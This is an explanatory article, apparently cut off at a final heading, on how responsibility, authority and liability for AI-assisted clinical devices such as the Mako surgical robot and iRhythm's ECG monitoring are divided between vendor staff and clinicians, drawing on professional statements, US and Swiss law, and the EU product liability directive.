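# Dividing responsibility for AI-assisted clinical devices between vendor staff and operating teams

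## Who runs an AI-assisted device during treatment

An AI-assisted clinical device is a medical device whose software interprets data, recommends an action or carries out part of a treatment. The software often uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, but some devices use conventional programming. Hospitals use these devices for tasks such as reading heart recordings, planning biopsies and cutting bone.

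The operating team and vendor staff often run an AI-assisted device together. The operating team is made up of the clinicians, employed or approved by the hospital, who use the device on the patient. Vendor staff are employees or contractors of the company that sold the device. They may be in the operating room, join by video link, or work in a centre that processes recordings from many clinics. Because two employers are involved, it is not obvious who should watch the device and train its users, who may overrule it, or who is responsible if the patient is harmed.

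### How much the device does by itself

Surgical robots show how widely these devices differ. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, for the first time or with new functions, on a five-level scale of autonomy.

Of the 49 robots, 42 are at Level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously. The da Vinci system is the familiar example. The four Level 2 robots can carry out a preprogrammed action for one particular task. AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet once the treatment map is complete. The three Level 3 robots also generate a plan for the individual patient. One proposes where to place biopsy needles in the prostate, and the doctor can change the proposal. Another, TSolution One, plans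 a joint replacement and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues found no robots at Level 4 or at Level 5, which is full autonomy.

Level numbers from different papers should be compared with care, because their scales differ. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, puts bone-milling robots at level 4 of a six-level scale, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea in eye surgery. It describes much the same behaviour as Lee and colleagues, in which a surgeon approves a plan and then supervises while a machine cuts, but numbers it differently.

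The term "AI" is also used loosely here. The FDA submissions for only two of the 49 robots included machine-learning functions. The makers of three more advertised such functions on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them.

The surgeon must still review the plan for every Level 2 and Level 3 robot and decide which automated actions the robot should execute. But the scale leaves out the vendor's employee, who may have drawn the plan that the surgeon is reviewing.

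### Vendor staff in the monitoring centre, on the line and in the room

The vendor staff furthest from the patient work in monitoring centres. iRhythm, a US company, sells a patch that records the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) for up to 14 days, after which the patient posts it back. According to iRhythm's *Zio ECG Utilization Service (ZEUS) System Instructions for Use*, a machine-learning algorithm then labels the beats and rhythms. The company's cardiographic technicians assess all of the algorithm's output, reclassify what they think is wrong and produce a report of preliminary findings. The physician first sees the results in this report, which is available on a website, and either accepts the findings or writes a different interpretation before signing.

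When iRhythm tested the second version of its algorithm against expert readings, only about 68% of the algorithm's ventricular rhythm labels (for rhythms arising in the heart's lower chambers) were correct before a technician reviewed them. iRhythm had also included more arrhythmias in the test set than ordinary patients have, so the share would probably be lower in everyday use. The physician therefore depends on technicians whom the vendor hires, trains and supervises. Yet under the clearance that the FDA (2026) gave a newer version of the platform in May, the prescribing or treating professional is responsible for interpretation and diagnosis. The clearance also excludes rhythms that need an urgent response, so the centre does not provide emergency monitoring.

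Other vendor staff take part in the procedure itself, from a distance. In catheter ablation, a physician threads thin instruments into the heart and destroys small areas of tissue that cause an abnormal rhythm. A mapping system shows the heart in three dimensions, and a field engineer usually operates it from the control room next door. Heeger, Vogler and colleagues (2024), in *Initial experience, safety, and feasibility using remote access or onsite technical support*, moved the engineer out of the hospital. In 50 procedures at a German heart centre, engineers worked from home, 70 to 290 kilometres away, with cameras, headphones and remote access to a mapping system made by Abbott. They handled all of its settings, the mapping and the analysis. (The example is about staffing: the study treats the system as mapping software and makes no claim about AI.)

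All 50 procedures reached their goal, as did 50 earlier ones with the same engineers on site. The connection never failed, so nobody had to use the back-up plan, which relied on physicians in the laboratory who could run the mapping system themselves with the engineer on the telephone. *Real-time technical support for guiding remotely ICD/CRT-D implantation* (Curcio, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller test of remote guidance for defibrillator implants, with the engineer still inside the hospital.

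Technical support from a vendor can come close to clinical work. In *EnSite Connected Care*, Abbott offers help from its own trained personnel with "case interpretation, mapping control and guidance". A footnote about live consultations on the same page leaves all decisions on diagnosis and treatment solely to the attending physician.

A remote employee can also take control of the equipment. BIOTRONIK, which makes pacemakers and defibrillators, lets a clinic connect its programming unit to a company representative. The clinician can keep control while the representative points to things on a shared screen, or can hand over control and take it back at any time. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Prasad, Tietz and colleagues, 2026) reports 38,943 such sessions in the United States over three years, with the representative in control in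 93% of them. Some of the authors work for BIOTRONIK, and these were device checks and programming sessions rather than operations, but the figure suggests that clinicians usually hand over control when they are free to do so.

In the third arrangement, an employee of the vendor is in the operating room. Stryker, a US device company, sells a robotic arm called Mako for hip and knee replacements and reports more than 2 million Mako procedures across 46 countries. A Mako product specialist employed by Stryker supports the surgery. Stryker's marketing page *mako smartrobotics economics* describes the system as planning based on three-dimensional CT scans combined with "haptic technology", meaning that the arm resists when the surgeon's tool reaches the edge of the planned cut. Stryker does not claim there that Mako uses AI, and Mako is not among the seven robots that Lee and colleagues placed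 at Levels 2 and 3. It is relevant here because its software helps to plan and constrain a treatment, and because Stryker has documented who does what in unusual detail.

### The Mako specialist's duties

Two undated training pages, Stryker's *Mako Product Specialist (MPS)* and Stryker's *Surgeon*, divide the work as follows.

| Step | Stryker's specialist | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | Confirms that it followed the protocol | Orders it |
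| Plan before surgery | Builds the bone model and the plan, unless Stryker's segmentation team makes the plan | Reviews and approves the plan with the specialist |
| Preparation | Leads a training session for staff before the first case; makes sure the system, instruments and implants are ready; runs the checks | No duty listed |
| Matching the patient's bone to the model ("registration") | May advise | May carry it out |
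| Screens during surgery | Moves through them and answers technical questions | Directs the specialist |
| Change of plan during surgery | Modifies the plan on the surgeon's direction | Decides, using data from the system |
| Robotic arm | Troubleshoots | Controls it |
| After surgery | Archives the case information; takes the system apart and stores it | No duty listed |

The vendor's specialist starts work well before the operation, marking out the bone on the CT scan ("segmentation") and drafting a plan for the implant. The surgeon has full authority to change or reject the plan.

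On the day of the operation, the specialist brings in the system, positions it, connects its parts and starts checks on the arm, the camera and the brakes. Stryker's *Mako set-up* requires every check to pass before the patient enters the room or receives the anaesthetic. It lists these checks among the actions of the hospital's sterile staff, but a few lines later describes them as utilities that the specialist runs. The specialist's own duty list also includes them, so it is fairly clear that Stryker intends this to be the specialist's job. But the set-up instructions do not specify who should keep the patient out of the room if a check fails.

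During surgery, the surgeon holds the robotic arm and the vendor's specialist works the screens. If the system's measurements show that the knee will be too tight, the surgeon may decide to adjust the implant's planned position and tell the specialist, who changes the plan in the software. If the specialist mishears or enters the wrong value, the surgeon can catch the mistake by checking the changed plan before cutting.

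Two job advertisements that Stryker had online in 2026 give the specialist further duties, but none of the decisions that the duty lists reserve for the surgeon. Stryker's *Associate Mako Product Specialist*, filed under "Sales and Marketing", lists training surgeons, operating-room staff and radiology staff, reporting complaints about the product, managing stock and processing sales orders. A Hong Kong version, Stryker's *Associate MAKO Product Specialist*, lists a similar mix of duties and requires the new employee to complete a Mako certification programme within the probation period. The advertisements show that the person who checks the machine and advises on registration also has a commercial role, which the training pages for hospital staff don't mention.

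### Four things that "responsible" can mean

People who argue about these arrangements often use "responsible" for four different things. Task responsibility is the duty to do a particular job, such as checking a scan. Authority is the recognised right to decide, including the right to stop or overrule the device. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and answer for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

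A hypothetical Mako case shows how the specialist's role differs from the surgeon's. A patient moves during the CT scan, the specialist confirms the scan as sound, the surgeon approves a plan based on it, and the new knee ends up badly aligned.

Stryker listed checking the scan among the specialist's tasks. The surgeon had authority over the plan and decided whether to go ahead. The specialist had no right to decide anything but may have had plenty of influence, since Stryker would like applicants to have the "ability to be persuasive in the absence of organizational authority".

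Accountability is split between the surgeon, who would ordinarily have to face the patient and explain, and the specialist, who has to answer to Stryker through the complaint reports its quality system requires. Each may know something the other needs for a full explanation, since the specialist archived the case information and the surgeon knows how the bone looked and felt.

Liability is the least settled question. A claim might name the surgeon, the hospital, Stryker or all of them, and the result would depend on the country, the contracts and what each side could prove. In the programme for a surgeon course that includes a session on planning a case with a specialist, Stryker tells surgeons always to rely on their own clinical judgment when deciding whether to use a product on a patient. That instruction does not obviously cover an employee's mistake in checking a scan. More autonomous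 devices add to the parties that could be liable. Congdon (2026) reports in *AI in the OR* that it remains unresolved who is at fault when an autonomous surgical system fails. *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, the Hamlyn Symposium's notice for a panel of surgeons and engineers, includes among the possible answers the surgeon as operator, the hospital as deployer, the developer as manufacturer and the company that integrates the system.

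A device's mode is the state that determines how it responds to a given input or event, so a person who mistakes the mode may take an action that would be right only in another mode. An automation surprise occurs when the device does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. To override the device is to stop it, reject its output or take manual control. With Mako, one person works at the screens and another, who has a different employer, holds the arm, so an action at the screens may surprise the person holding the arm.

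There are three main views on who should be responsible for an AI-assisted device during treatment. The first is that the operating team is responsible for the treatment, whoever else is in the room, because it cares for the patient and makes the final decision. The second is that the vendor is responsible for what it designs and monitors, because it knows the device best and its staff do much of the work. The third is that neither side should bear all the responsibility by default, and that the vendor, hospital and team should divide the duties in writing before the first patient arrives.

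## The view that the operating team stays responsible

People who hold this view accept that vendor staff may know the device better than anyone else in the room, but they argue that knowing a device is different from treating a patient with it. In their view, vendor staff inform and assist, while the clinician decides what to do and is accountable for the result. This remains true when a vendor's representative has task responsibility for a job such as testing a pacemaker lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. The view does not fully settle who is liable, because someone who gives the clinician final authority can still expect the manufacturer to pay when a machine breaks.

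In its *Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient* (2026), the American College of Surgeons holds the surgeon or group of surgeons responsible for preparing the patient, for the safe and competent performance of the operation, and for care afterwards. Several surgeons may divide these duties if they explicitly hand over to one another. The statement does not mention vendor staff or AI.

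Nurses' organisations take a similar view. The American Nurses Association holds nurses accountable for their own decisions and actions in *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, and treats technology as an aid to their knowledge and skill. The Association of periOperative Registered Nurses (AORN), which represents operating-room nurses in the United States, released a guideline on AI in June. AORN (2026) describes AI as a support for clinical judgment and wants hospitals to check the competence of staff who use it.

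### What representatives may do in the operating room

The most direct rules on vendor staff predate the current interest in AI. The American College of Surgeons' *Revised Statement on Healthcare Industry Representatives in the Operating Room* (2016), which the College still publishes, treats a representative as an adviser who attends at the surgeon's discretion. Representatives should not practise surgery or nursing, take part in medical decisions, scrub in or have direct contact with the patient. The surgeon monitors them or asks the nurse to. The patient should know that a representative is there and why.

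The College also expects the surgical team to have trained on the device and shown competence before the procedure. A representative's presence is not a substitute for either. As the one exception to its hands-off rule, the College allows representatives to help with "remote calibration or adjustment" of devices such as pacemakers and lasers, to the surgeon's and the manufacturer's specifications.

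That exception dates to at least May 2000, when AORN issued a statement reprinted in Relias Media's *New statement addresses sales reps in the OR*. AORN wrote it after a patient died at Beth Israel Medical Center in New York, following a procedure in which a sales representative had operated the electrosurgery system, which cuts tissue with an electric current. The statement barred representatives from scrubbing in but let those with specialised training perform "remote calibration" to the surgeon's specifications. AORN did not define "remote", but it probably meant working at the controls, away from the patient, rather than from another building.

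The current text, which AORN (2020) published and, according to AORN's *Position Statements & Guidance*, reaffirmed in 2025, omits the word "remote". Representatives may now perform calibration or synchronisation to "adjust or program devices", including implanted electronic devices, radio-frequency devices and lasers. In exchange, AORN asks for more control: the hospital must credential the representative for this work, the representative must show proof of specialised education, and the physician must supervise. AORN also bars representatives from entering the sterile field or opening sterile supplies, and tells them to decline requests outside their approved role. The same limits apply to representatives who used to be nurses.

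Permission to program a device matters more when software determines much of what the device does. A representative who enters a value the physician dictated clearly follows the rule. The rule also seems to allow a representative to suggest a value and enter it after the physician nods, but then it is harder to say who made the decision. AORN values representatives for expertise that helps the team "make critical, real-time choices".

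Stryker's Mako specialist, who changes the surgical plan on the surgeon's direction, fits these rules fairly well during the operation. But the rules, which both organisations wrote for the procedure room, don't cover the plan that the specialist drafted beforehand or the iRhythm technicians who correct an algorithm's labels in a monitoring centre. The American College of Surgeons also says its statement is general guidance and not a standard of care, so a hospital that wants binding limits has to write its own policy.

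### Japan's position on remote monitoring

Japanese heart specialists have extended the view to work outside the procedure room. Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus Statement*, set out the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's position on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators and heart recorders that send data and alerts to the manufacturer's servers. Nurses and clinical engineers analyse the data. Physicians interpret the results, choose the treatment and are responsible overall for the monitoring.

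In Japan, employees of device manufacturers may not monitor or care for patients on behalf of clinicians. Watanabe and colleagues restate this limit, acknowledge that many hospitals struggle to staff the work, and suggest software that gathers several manufacturers' data for the hospital's own staff. They make the manufacturer responsible for training clinicians, providing a reliable service, telling the hospital promptly when a connection fails, and reporting recalls, ideally within 24 hours. Japan also limits each department to four free visits in four months from manufacturers' staff supporting a newly delivered device. After that, the department needs a paid contract.

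The statement is about implants rather than stick-on patches like iRhythm's, and it does not depend on whether the software uses AI. Still, its division of responsibility differs from that of iRhythm's service, in which vendor technicians sort the findings before the physician sees them.

Watanabe and colleagues give their strongest class of recommendation to putting a physician-led team in charge, but they base it on expert opinion, their lowest level of evidence. They do cite randomised trials that support remote monitoring itself. In one, the median time from an arrhythmia to medical intervention was one day with remote monitoring and 35.5 days with clinic visits. That comparison cannot show whether a hospital team monitors better than a vendor's team would.

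### The case for leaving the decision with a clinician

During an operation there may be no time to settle a disagreement. If the surgeon thinks a cut looks wrong and the specialist thinks the measurements are fine, someone must have the final say, and everyone should know in advance who that is. The pilot in command has a comparable role in aviation. The need for a final say is a strong argument for a single decision-maker, but it does not by itself show that the decision-maker should be a clinician, or that nobody else should be accountable for what happened.

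Defenders of the view point to the clinician's knowledge of the patient. A vendor's specialist who has studied the scan may understand the shape of the knee very well, but the surgeon should also know about the patient's heart disease, what the patient hopes to do after the operation and which risks the patient has accepted. The clinician also holds a licence that a regulator can restrict or withdraw, while a vendor's employee ordinarily answers to the vendor and has no licence to treat that patient.

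Vendor staff also work for a company that profits from the use of its product. AORN warns hospitals that representatives may influence which products physicians choose. Clinicians can have financial interests too. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) cites a study that found that surgeons who received more industry payments used surgical robots more. The vendor's commercial interest is therefore a good reason to keep it from making the final decision, but a weaker reason to assume that the surgeon will be impartial.

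### The learned intermediary in American law

The learned intermediary doctrine in American product law fits this view closely. A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its products about their dangers. For prescription drugs, and for devices that patients can get only through a physician, the manufacturer must instead warn the physician, and if that warning is adequate, it usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. The physician, as the "learned intermediary", understands the warning, weighs it against the patient's condition and discusses the risks with the patient.

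The doctrine is narrower than the view it supports. It concerns warnings, so it does not excuse a manufacturer for designing or building a device badly. It also does not protect a manufacturer that gave the physician an inadequate warning, or settle who is responsible when the vendor's employee makes a mistake during treatment.

Courts have used similar reasoning about vendor employees who attend procedures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) describes several cases in a paper by two lawyers. One was litigation counsel for the device company Medtronic, so the paper gives the vendor's side. In *Kennedy v. Medtronic*, an Illinois case from 2006, a physician implanted a pacemaker at his clinic and put the lead in the wrong chamber of the heart. The patient later died. His family argued that Medtronic's employee should have warned about operating in an outpatient clinic and helped to place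 the lead correctly.

The judges rejected both claims. The employee did not have the physician's medical skill or knowledge of the patient, and a duty to delay or prevent the procedure would have put the company in the middle of the doctor–patient relationship. She was there only to make sure that the lead was correctly calibrated and working, so she was not responsible for where the physician put it.

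By contrast, in *Malander v. Medtronic*, an Indiana case from 2013, the court declined to dismiss a claim that the vendor's staff had taken on a duty and failed to meet it. A representative had tested a patient's leads during a defibrillator replacement and found no problem. The physician then called the company's helpline, whose staff did not tell him that some readings arguably favoured replacing the lead. The patient died about a month later.

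The Washington Legal Foundation paper treats *Malander* as a rare exception, but the case may be more useful than *Kennedy* for AI-assisted devices. The family in *Kennedy* wanted the representative to take over part of the physician's job, whereas the family in *Malander* complained about the technical help that the vendor's staff were there to give. Checking a scan or correcting an algorithm's output looks more like technical help than like part of the physician's job.

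The two lawyers also explain that hospitals need representatives because doctors "cannot reasonably be expected to have in-depth knowledge" of every new model. That is a fair defence of having a representative in the room, but it is awkward for the lawyers' own side because the learned intermediary doctrine assumes a physician who understands the product well enough to judge its risks.

### Trusting a colleague and trusting a robot in Swiss law

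A related question in Swiss criminal law is when a surgeon may rely on someone else's work without checking all of it. De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots* that members of a surgical team can invoke a principle of trust, which began in road traffic law. Each may expect the others to take proper care unless there is a concrete sign that they are not. A surgeon can therefore rely on the anaesthetist and is not ordinarily responsible for the anaesthetist's mistakes.

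De Snaijer concludes that surgeons cannot rely on a robot as they would on a colleague. No statute or court decision settles the point, but courts have allowed such reliance only on people, and a robot cannot bear criminal responsibility. If the law let surgeons trust a robot this way and it injured a patient, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

The surgeon must understand the robot, supervise it, judge whether its warnings are correct and be able to finish the operation without it. A surgeon who cannot do these things may be negligent simply for taking on the operation. But the surgeon has not breached the duty of care if the robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon in the same position could not have regained control in time.

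De Snaijer thinks the present burden is still too heavy, since a surgeon who had to check every small movement would lose much of the benefit of using a robot. De Snaijer proposes letting surgeons extend the principle of trust to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe, while still supervising them in a more limited way.

This analysis is hard to apply to vendor staff. They are human, so the principle of trust could in theory cover them. But surgeons must select, instruct and monitor the assistants and nurses to whom they delegate work, and they may have had no say in choosing or training the vendor's specialist. Treating people and software differently could also produce an odd result. If a specialist outlined a bone wrongly on the scan and the surgeon relied on the outline, the surgeon might be able to plead reasonable trust in a colleague, but that defence would not be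 available if the robot's software had drawn the same outline.

### Whether clinicians can answer for what they cannot see

The main objection to this view is that it makes clinicians answer for device behaviour they can neither see nor control. A surgeon can watch a robot cut bone without knowing that the software has misjudged the bone's position. A physician who reads a report from a monitoring centre may have no reason to suspect that it leaves out an abnormal rhythm. Jacobs, a surgeon, writes that responsibility becomes ambiguous when AI contributes to harm.

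Defenders reply that clinicians choose to use the device and can stop it. This reply is partly a moral judgment that someone who exposes a patient to a risky machine, and can still stop it, should answer for the outcome. People can reasonably disagree about that judgment, which experiments can't settle.

The claim that the clinician can stop the device may be true of one device and false of another. A stop button is not enough to make it true. The clinician has to notice that something is wrong, know how to intervene, do so before the damage is done, and have a safe way to continue or end the treatment. With a waterjet or a bone mill, that may mean reacting within seconds. With a monitoring report, there may be no action to stop, and the clinician can only question the report's conclusion.

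Whether clinicians choose the device is also partly a question of fact. A hospital may buy the device and expect its surgeons to use it, a situation that De Snaijer leaves out of the Swiss analysis. A surgeon who could refuse only by sending the patient elsewhere has less choice than the reply implies.

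## The view that the vendor should answer for what it designs and monitors

If clinicians cannot see what a device is doing, the company that built it seems better placed to answer for the harm. On this view, the party best able to know about a risk and reduce it should be accountable for it. For the device's software, its warnings and the work of its monitoring staff, that party is usually the vendor. A surgeon learns about a robot mostly from the operations in one hospital, while the vendor can change the software and receives complaints from every hospital that owns the robot.

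Supporters can still leave the final decision on treatment to the surgeon.

### The American Medical Association's principle

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopted a version of this principle in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2025. The AMA wants liability and incentives aligned so that whoever is "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and to prevent harm does so through design, development, validation and implementation. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the policy alongside a proposal for laws against using AI in place of a physician.

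The AMA's policy is most demanding for autonomous AI that screens, diagnoses or treats. Developers must accept liability for harm that arises directly from a system failure or misdiagnosis, carry suitable insurance and reflect this in their agreements with users. A hospital or insurer takes the liability if it requires physicians to use an AI system and this prevents them from reducing the risk. So does anyone who imposes a "gag clause", a contract term that keeps flaws or patient harm secret. The AMA adds that physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

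The AMA represents the people who would benefit from this policy, so the policy's reach deserves a close look. The clause on developers covers autonomous systems, but surgeons continuously control most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues counted. Those robots fall under only the general principle, which can apply to two parties at once. Stryker is best placed to know how often its software misjudges the edge of a bone, but the surgeon is best placed to stop the cut. The AMA also wants a licensed physician to be able to override AI in nearly all medical decisions, so it would keep authority with physicians while moving much of the liability to developers.

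In June 2026 the AMA added policies on auditing AI tools, including after significant changes to a model (Physicians Practice, 2026). The AMA's principle on liability was still part of the debate in October, when a dispute became public over AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The two sides disagree about who will control the agents and be responsible for them.

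According to Anderson, health care providers in most US states remain liable when they use an AI tool. Hospitals worry about using agents for high-risk work, and about agents leaving the hospital's protected systems and exposing patients' private information. Tanner quotes no AI company, so the companies' side is missing. The software in dispute also acts largely by itself, with no equivalent of the Mako specialist standing beside the user.

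### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the unfairness that this view is meant to correct. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

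One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she also points to the design of the control room and to managers who had left a recurring blockage unresolved.

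Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, explains how this can happen even when investigators are careful. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed under those rules, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. A surgical robot could produce the same result if it stopped within its specification and left the surgeon with a half-cut bone, because an investigator who checked only the robot would find nothing wrong.

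Elish does not discuss surgeons, and how well the idea fits them depends on what they can see and change. A surgeon who holds Mako's arm and carries on although the bone feels wrong has real control and can fairly be blamed. But if the specialist has outlined the bone wrongly and the screen shows a clean match, the surgeon is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. Patients suing over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, similarly allege that it misled surgeons about where their instruments were. The idea fits best when a physician signs a monitoring report that leaves out an abnormal rhythm.

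There is also some evidence that people do not automatically blame the clinician. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

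American jurors may be fairly sympathetic to physicians too. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations in which legal scholars think a physician could be liable for a patient's injury. The physician either ignores an AI system's correct recommendation of standard care or follows its mistaken recommendation of non-standard care. In experiments, people acting as jurors often cleared physicians who had followed such a mistaken recommendation. Victor Schwartz, a product liability lawyer, says in Citeline's *More Robots In The Operating Room Could Mean More Lawsuits* that jurors identify with doctors more easily than with device makers.

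This doesn't refute Elish, who writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but a surgeon seems less likely than a control-room worker to take the blame for a machine. The vendor's specialist may be more exposed to blame, because the specialist works close to the device but has no authority over the treatment. A supporter of this view should therefore want the company to answer for the software, not just its most junior employee in the room.

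### Vendors that have accepted some liability

A few companies have accepted part of this responsibility. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* describes it as the first autonomous AI system the FDA authorised, with a computer rather than a person making the diagnosis.

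Its creator, the physician Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues have set out who should be liable for such systems. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, summarises their position. The creator of an autonomous product should be liable for harm from the product if the clinic used it properly and for its approved purpose. The clinic is responsible for proper use. If the AI only assists a clinician who can judge its output independently, the clinician remains liable.

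The company also seems to have had insurance early on. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*, from 2019, mentions malpractice and liability cover for a recently launched autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, almost certainly IDx-DR.

On these terms, the creator would answer for a missed diagnosis if the patient was suitable and the clinic had done the test correctly, but not if the clinic had tested someone outside the approved group. The position also would not help a surgeon whose robot assists with a knee replacement. A company can probably accept liability more easily when its device does one narrow job and leaves the user little to decide.

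A vendor's public position also doesn't determine the terms of its contracts. Saenz and colleagues, including Abràmoff, explain that AI creators may try to negotiate a limit on their total liability to a hospital and may ask the hospital to cover their losses when its own staff caused the harm. A hospital that has heard a vendor promise to stand behind its product should check whether the contract contains either term.

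The newer example is Doctronic, a Utah company with state permission to let its AI renew prescriptions in a pilot project. Tyroch describes the AI as renewing them independently, while Tanner calls the renewals "AI-assisted". Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks more technology companies may come to accept some of the liability, especially for partly autonomous systems.

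The insurance is weaker evidence than it may seem. It suggests that Doctronic expects claims and wants money available to pay them, but an insurer pays only within the policy's terms, which Tanner does not describe. Buying insurance also doesn't commit a company to admitting fault. The pilot covers prescription renewals, so it cannot show how a vendor would share liability for a first prescription, let alone an operation.

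### When live help creates a legal duty

In American law, a company that had no duty to help a physician can acquire one by choosing to help. The usual basis is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. It covers anyone who takes on a service for one person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else. In an operating room, the vendor provides the service to the physician to help protect the patient.

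A helper must take reasonable care. A careless helper may be liable for the patient's injury if the carelessness increased the risk, if the helper had taken over a duty the physician owed the patient, or if the injury happened because someone relied on the help. Lavelle and Gorbey (2014), in *The Medical Device Manufacturer's Alleged "Duty to Instruct or Train"*, count at least 35 states whose courts have adopted or relied on this rule.

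*Medtronic, Inc. v. Malander*, the Indiana case about advice on a defibrillator lead, shows how the rule works. According to the opinion (Barnes, 2013), the physician knew that this model of lead had a failure rate of 34.6%, and the patient's defibrillator had recorded nine episodes of signals too close together to be real heartbeats.

During the surgery, in December 2006, the physician telephoned Medtronic to ask whether the signals meant that the lead was failing. A technician told him not to worry because they didn't mean anything, and the physician left the lead in place. The defibrillator recorded 361 more signals in the second half of December, and on 31 December the patient had the dangerous heart rhythm that preceded his death. According to the family, Medtronic had already told its technicians in internal memos that such signals indicated lead failure.

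Medtronic argued that the physician was in charge and had the same information as its technicians, who were not allowed to practise medicine. The family replied that they expected competent technical advice, not a medical decision, and the court agreed. Medtronic conceded that it had "at most" taken on a duty to give technical support in a reasonable and prudent way.

The court ruled only that the case could not be decided without a trial, because the evidence conflicted on whether Medtronic had taken on a duty. Medtronic had testimony that so few signals would not have been a concern. The court did not find that the company had been negligent or had caused the death.

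The family had also complained about the lead's design and warnings, but they accepted that federal law blocked those claims, as it does many state-law claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. The claim about the telephone advice survived because it concerned what Medtronic's staff had said about one patient's lead. This is awkward for people who want the vendor to answer for what it designs, since a patient may find it easier to sue over a telephone call than over the device. Federal law is generally less of an obstacle to claims about devices that the FDA has cleared by a less demanding route, including many surgical robots.

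A California court reached a different result in *Smith v. St. Jude Medical*, also in 2013. *Limited Duty of Care Owed by Pacemaker Salesperson to Patient-Decedent* recounts that a patient died after a pacemaker implant perforated her heart and aorta. Her family argued that the company's representative had guided the placement of the leads. The court found that he had not told the doctor how or where to insert them and had not taken on a duty to guide the doctor.

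Lavelle and Gorbey, who defend device companies, think the important distinction is between giving a physician information on request and making decisions about the patient's care. This distinction explains *Smith*, and also *Kennedy*, where the physician put a pacemaker lead in the wrong chamber. It doesn't explain *Malander* very well, because the physician there had asked for information and the family's complaint was that the answer was wrong.

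Vendors seem to face liability more often when their staff depart from the company's written guidance. Lavelle and Gorbey describe an Ohio case, *Zappola v. Stryker Leibinger*, in which a representative recommended a product for closing a hole in a patient's skull. The hole was nearly twice the size the product was intended for, and the representative did not tell the surgeon this. In *Hurley v. Heart Physicians*, from Connecticut, a representative allegedly slowed a pacemaker from 60 to 40 beats a minute to make an ageing battery last longer. The court said a trial should decide whether this was consistent with the manual. By contrast, Barnes describes a case in which a patient could not sue over a representative's estimate of battery life, because it matched the approved labelling.

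A claim over a Mako specialist's check of a CT scan would therefore probably be easier to win if the scan clearly broke Stryker's protocol than if the specialist followed the protocol but made a difficult judgment that turned out to be wrong.

### What changes in European law

European Union law already makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, even without proof of carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 updates those rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Devices on the market by then stay under the old rules.

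Under the new Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the device or on a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. Its introductory text mentions health monitoring through a product's sensors, so the software side of a service like iRhythm's might qualify. Spoken advice from a specialist in the operating room is not a digital service, so a claim about bad advice would probably depend on each country's negligence law.

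The Directive also changes liability for software updates. A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A vendor that changes its algorithm after the sale can therefore be liable if a defect in the new version harms a patient. If the vendor supplied a safety update and the hospital never installed it, the vendor has a much better defence.

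Patients must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not comply, the court must presume a defect. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The vendor can then try to rebut the presumption. These rules may matter more to an injured patient than the new definition of a product, because the vendor usually holds the records that would reveal a software fault.

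Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and patients will sue under those laws. The change does not remove the clinician's duties. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which reviews the European position, explains that physicians do not guarantee a device against technical errors but must use it with due care. It also warns that opaque AI makes errors very hard for physicians to recognise.

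### Whether vendors can control clinical use

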